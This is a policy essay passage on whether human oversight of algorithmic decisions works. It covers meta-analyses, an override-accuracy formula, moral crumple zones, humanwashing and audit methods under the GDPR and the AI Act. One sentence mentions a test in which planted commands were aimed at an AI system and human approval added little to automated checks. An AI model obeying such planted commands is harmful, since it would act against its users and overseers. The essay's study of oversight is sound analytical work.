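Lawmakers generally assume that human oversight works. Ben Green's 2022 review of 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms found little evidence that people could do what the policies expected of them. Worse, he argued, the policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms" (quoted in Wilson, Swana and colleagues, *Humanwashing*, 2026). An agency could adopt a bad system because a person would check it, then blame that person when it went wrong. Green wanted agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight worked before they adopted an algorithm, and to submit that evidence to public review.

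In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something tended to show gains. The combination also showed gains when people alone outperformed the AI, and losses when the AI did better.

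A simple calculation shows why this would happen. Suppose that a person and an AI answer the same yes-or-no question. The person is right with probability h and the AI with probability a, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the person is right in a share of cases equal to

q = h(1 − a) / [h(1 − a) + a(1 − h)]

If the person is right 80% of the time and the AI 70%, the person is right in 63% of their disagreements, so overriding the AI usually helps. If the AI improves to 95%, the same person is right in only 17% of them, and an override is far more likely to replace a correct answer with a wrong one than to fix a mistake. This assumes the person can't tell which disagreements she is likely to be right about, as she might if she had read a file that the AI hadn't.

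Wilson and colleagues infer from the meta-analysis that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. That doesn't follow, because the experiments compared the human and AI together with whichever was better alone. Suppose a better AI raises a team's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but would have reached 95% by itself. This comparison would show a loss of 5 points, even though the team is 5 points more accurate than before.

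Both studies tested AI systems that are now outdated. The experiments in the meta-analysis were published between 2020 and mid-2023, before any of today's models existed. In Anthropic's 2026 test with planted commands, human approval likewise added almost nothing to the automated check, but the test covered only one task, and the testers had no special knowledge of the projects. As models improve, a general requirement to add a person will more often lower accuracy.

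The meta-analysis also sets a higher standard than the law does. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between taking over when a system fails, catching its errors, and achieving synergy, in which the human and the AI together outperform either alone. Article 14 aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so an overseer who slightly lowers average accuracy but prevents one disaster a year may be well worth having. An experiment with a few hundred ordinary cases would probably not detect that benefit.

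### Someone who answers for the decision

There is also a case for human oversight even if the machine were always more accurate. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan because the applicant missed three payments, and she missed them while in hospital. She may want to explain this to someone who can respond, and to hear a reason from a person who has to defend it. The bank may also decide that payments missed in hospital shouldn't count against anyone. A model can apply that exception once it exists, but someone with the authority to speak for the bank has to make it and justify it to the next applicant.

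Article 22 of the GDPR partly protects officials' ability to make exceptions by giving people the right to state their view and contest certain automated decisions. Officials can also misuse this ability to favor friends, so they should record the reason for each exception to let colleagues compare it with other cases.

This argument supports letting applicants reach a person who has the power to change the decision. It doesn't support having a person sign every decision, because the thousands of people whose loans the model approved have nothing to contest.

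In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned that people who oversee automated systems can become what she called moral crumple zones. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the human operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure in the same way, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Much of the blame fell on the operators, although a light on their control panel had suggested that a valve was closed when it was stuck open.

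The AI Act gives the employee who reviews the system's output some protection, because it places its duties on providers and deployers. That doesn't stop an employer from disciplining her. A fair rule would hold a reviewer responsible only for errors she had the information, time and power to prevent. The manager who chose the system and set the number of cases per hour should answer for the rest. This would also be more useful, since the manager can fix the cause.

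Wilson and colleagues think that companies exploit the comforting sound of a "human in the loop". They call this humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how environmentally friendly its products are. They object partly to the metaphor, because a loan decision has no return path like that of a remotely operated robot, whose sensors send information to a person who sends instructions back. This objection seems minor, since people can use a poor metaphor and still check decisions well.

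Wilson and colleagues argue that if a person's involvement takes a decision outside Article 22, the applicant loses the article's protection and may learn very little about what that person did. A company then has a reason to add a human for show. The SCHUFA ruling makes this harder to get away with, but somebody still has to find out what the human does in practice. Wilson and colleagues don't measure how common this humanwashing is, but they propose surveys and workplace observation to learn how often and how people overrule AI.

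### Evidence a regulator could ask for

Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act distinguishes the know-how a model has from the know-how it lacks. Whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies depends on how a decision is made and how much it affects someone. The AI Act mostly classifies systems by their use. A tool that ranks job applicants is therefore usually high-risk, whether it checks for a required licence, which takes almost no judgement, or predicts who will get on with the team, which depends heavily on what Collins would call collective knowledge.

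The Act does leave room for the distinction. It exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, and it requires oversight to suit the risks and the context of use. A regulator could also read an overseer's "necessary competence" to include knowledge of the setting. Article 14's list, however, is mainly about understanding the machine. Someone who has passed a course on a university's admissions software may understand it very well without knowing that one local school marks far more harshly than the others. The deployer should have to state what knowledge the overseer has that the system lacks, and how she acquired it. If the deployer can't name any, the regulator has good reason to doubt that her approval adds much.

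To assess whether human review improves results, a regulator could start with the overrides, the cases where the reviewer changed the machine's answer. In yes-or-no decisions, human review removes more errors than it adds exactly when more than half of the overrides are right. The deployer can give a random sample of overrides to independent experts, who judge each case without knowing which answer came from the machine. If they find that the reviewer was right in 130 of 200 cases, the review corrected 130 errors and added 70. The margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so the true share of correct overrides is very likely above half.

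That test takes little work because overrides are usually a small share of decisions, but a reviewer could pass it by overruling one obvious mistake a year and approving everything else. The regulator would also need a sample of approved cases to see how many errors the reviewer missed. The experts should record how much harm each mistake could have done.

Errors are harder to measure when experts disagree about the right answer. Any careful outsider can check whether an applicant holds a licence, but experts may disagree about whether she would suit the team, or whether months in hospital should excuse missed payments, as radiologists did about tumour outlines. A regulator can't turn such a disagreement into an error rate. It can ask the deployer to show that a person with authority considered the case, heard the applicant and gave a reason, and it can check whether such reasons ever change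 a decision.
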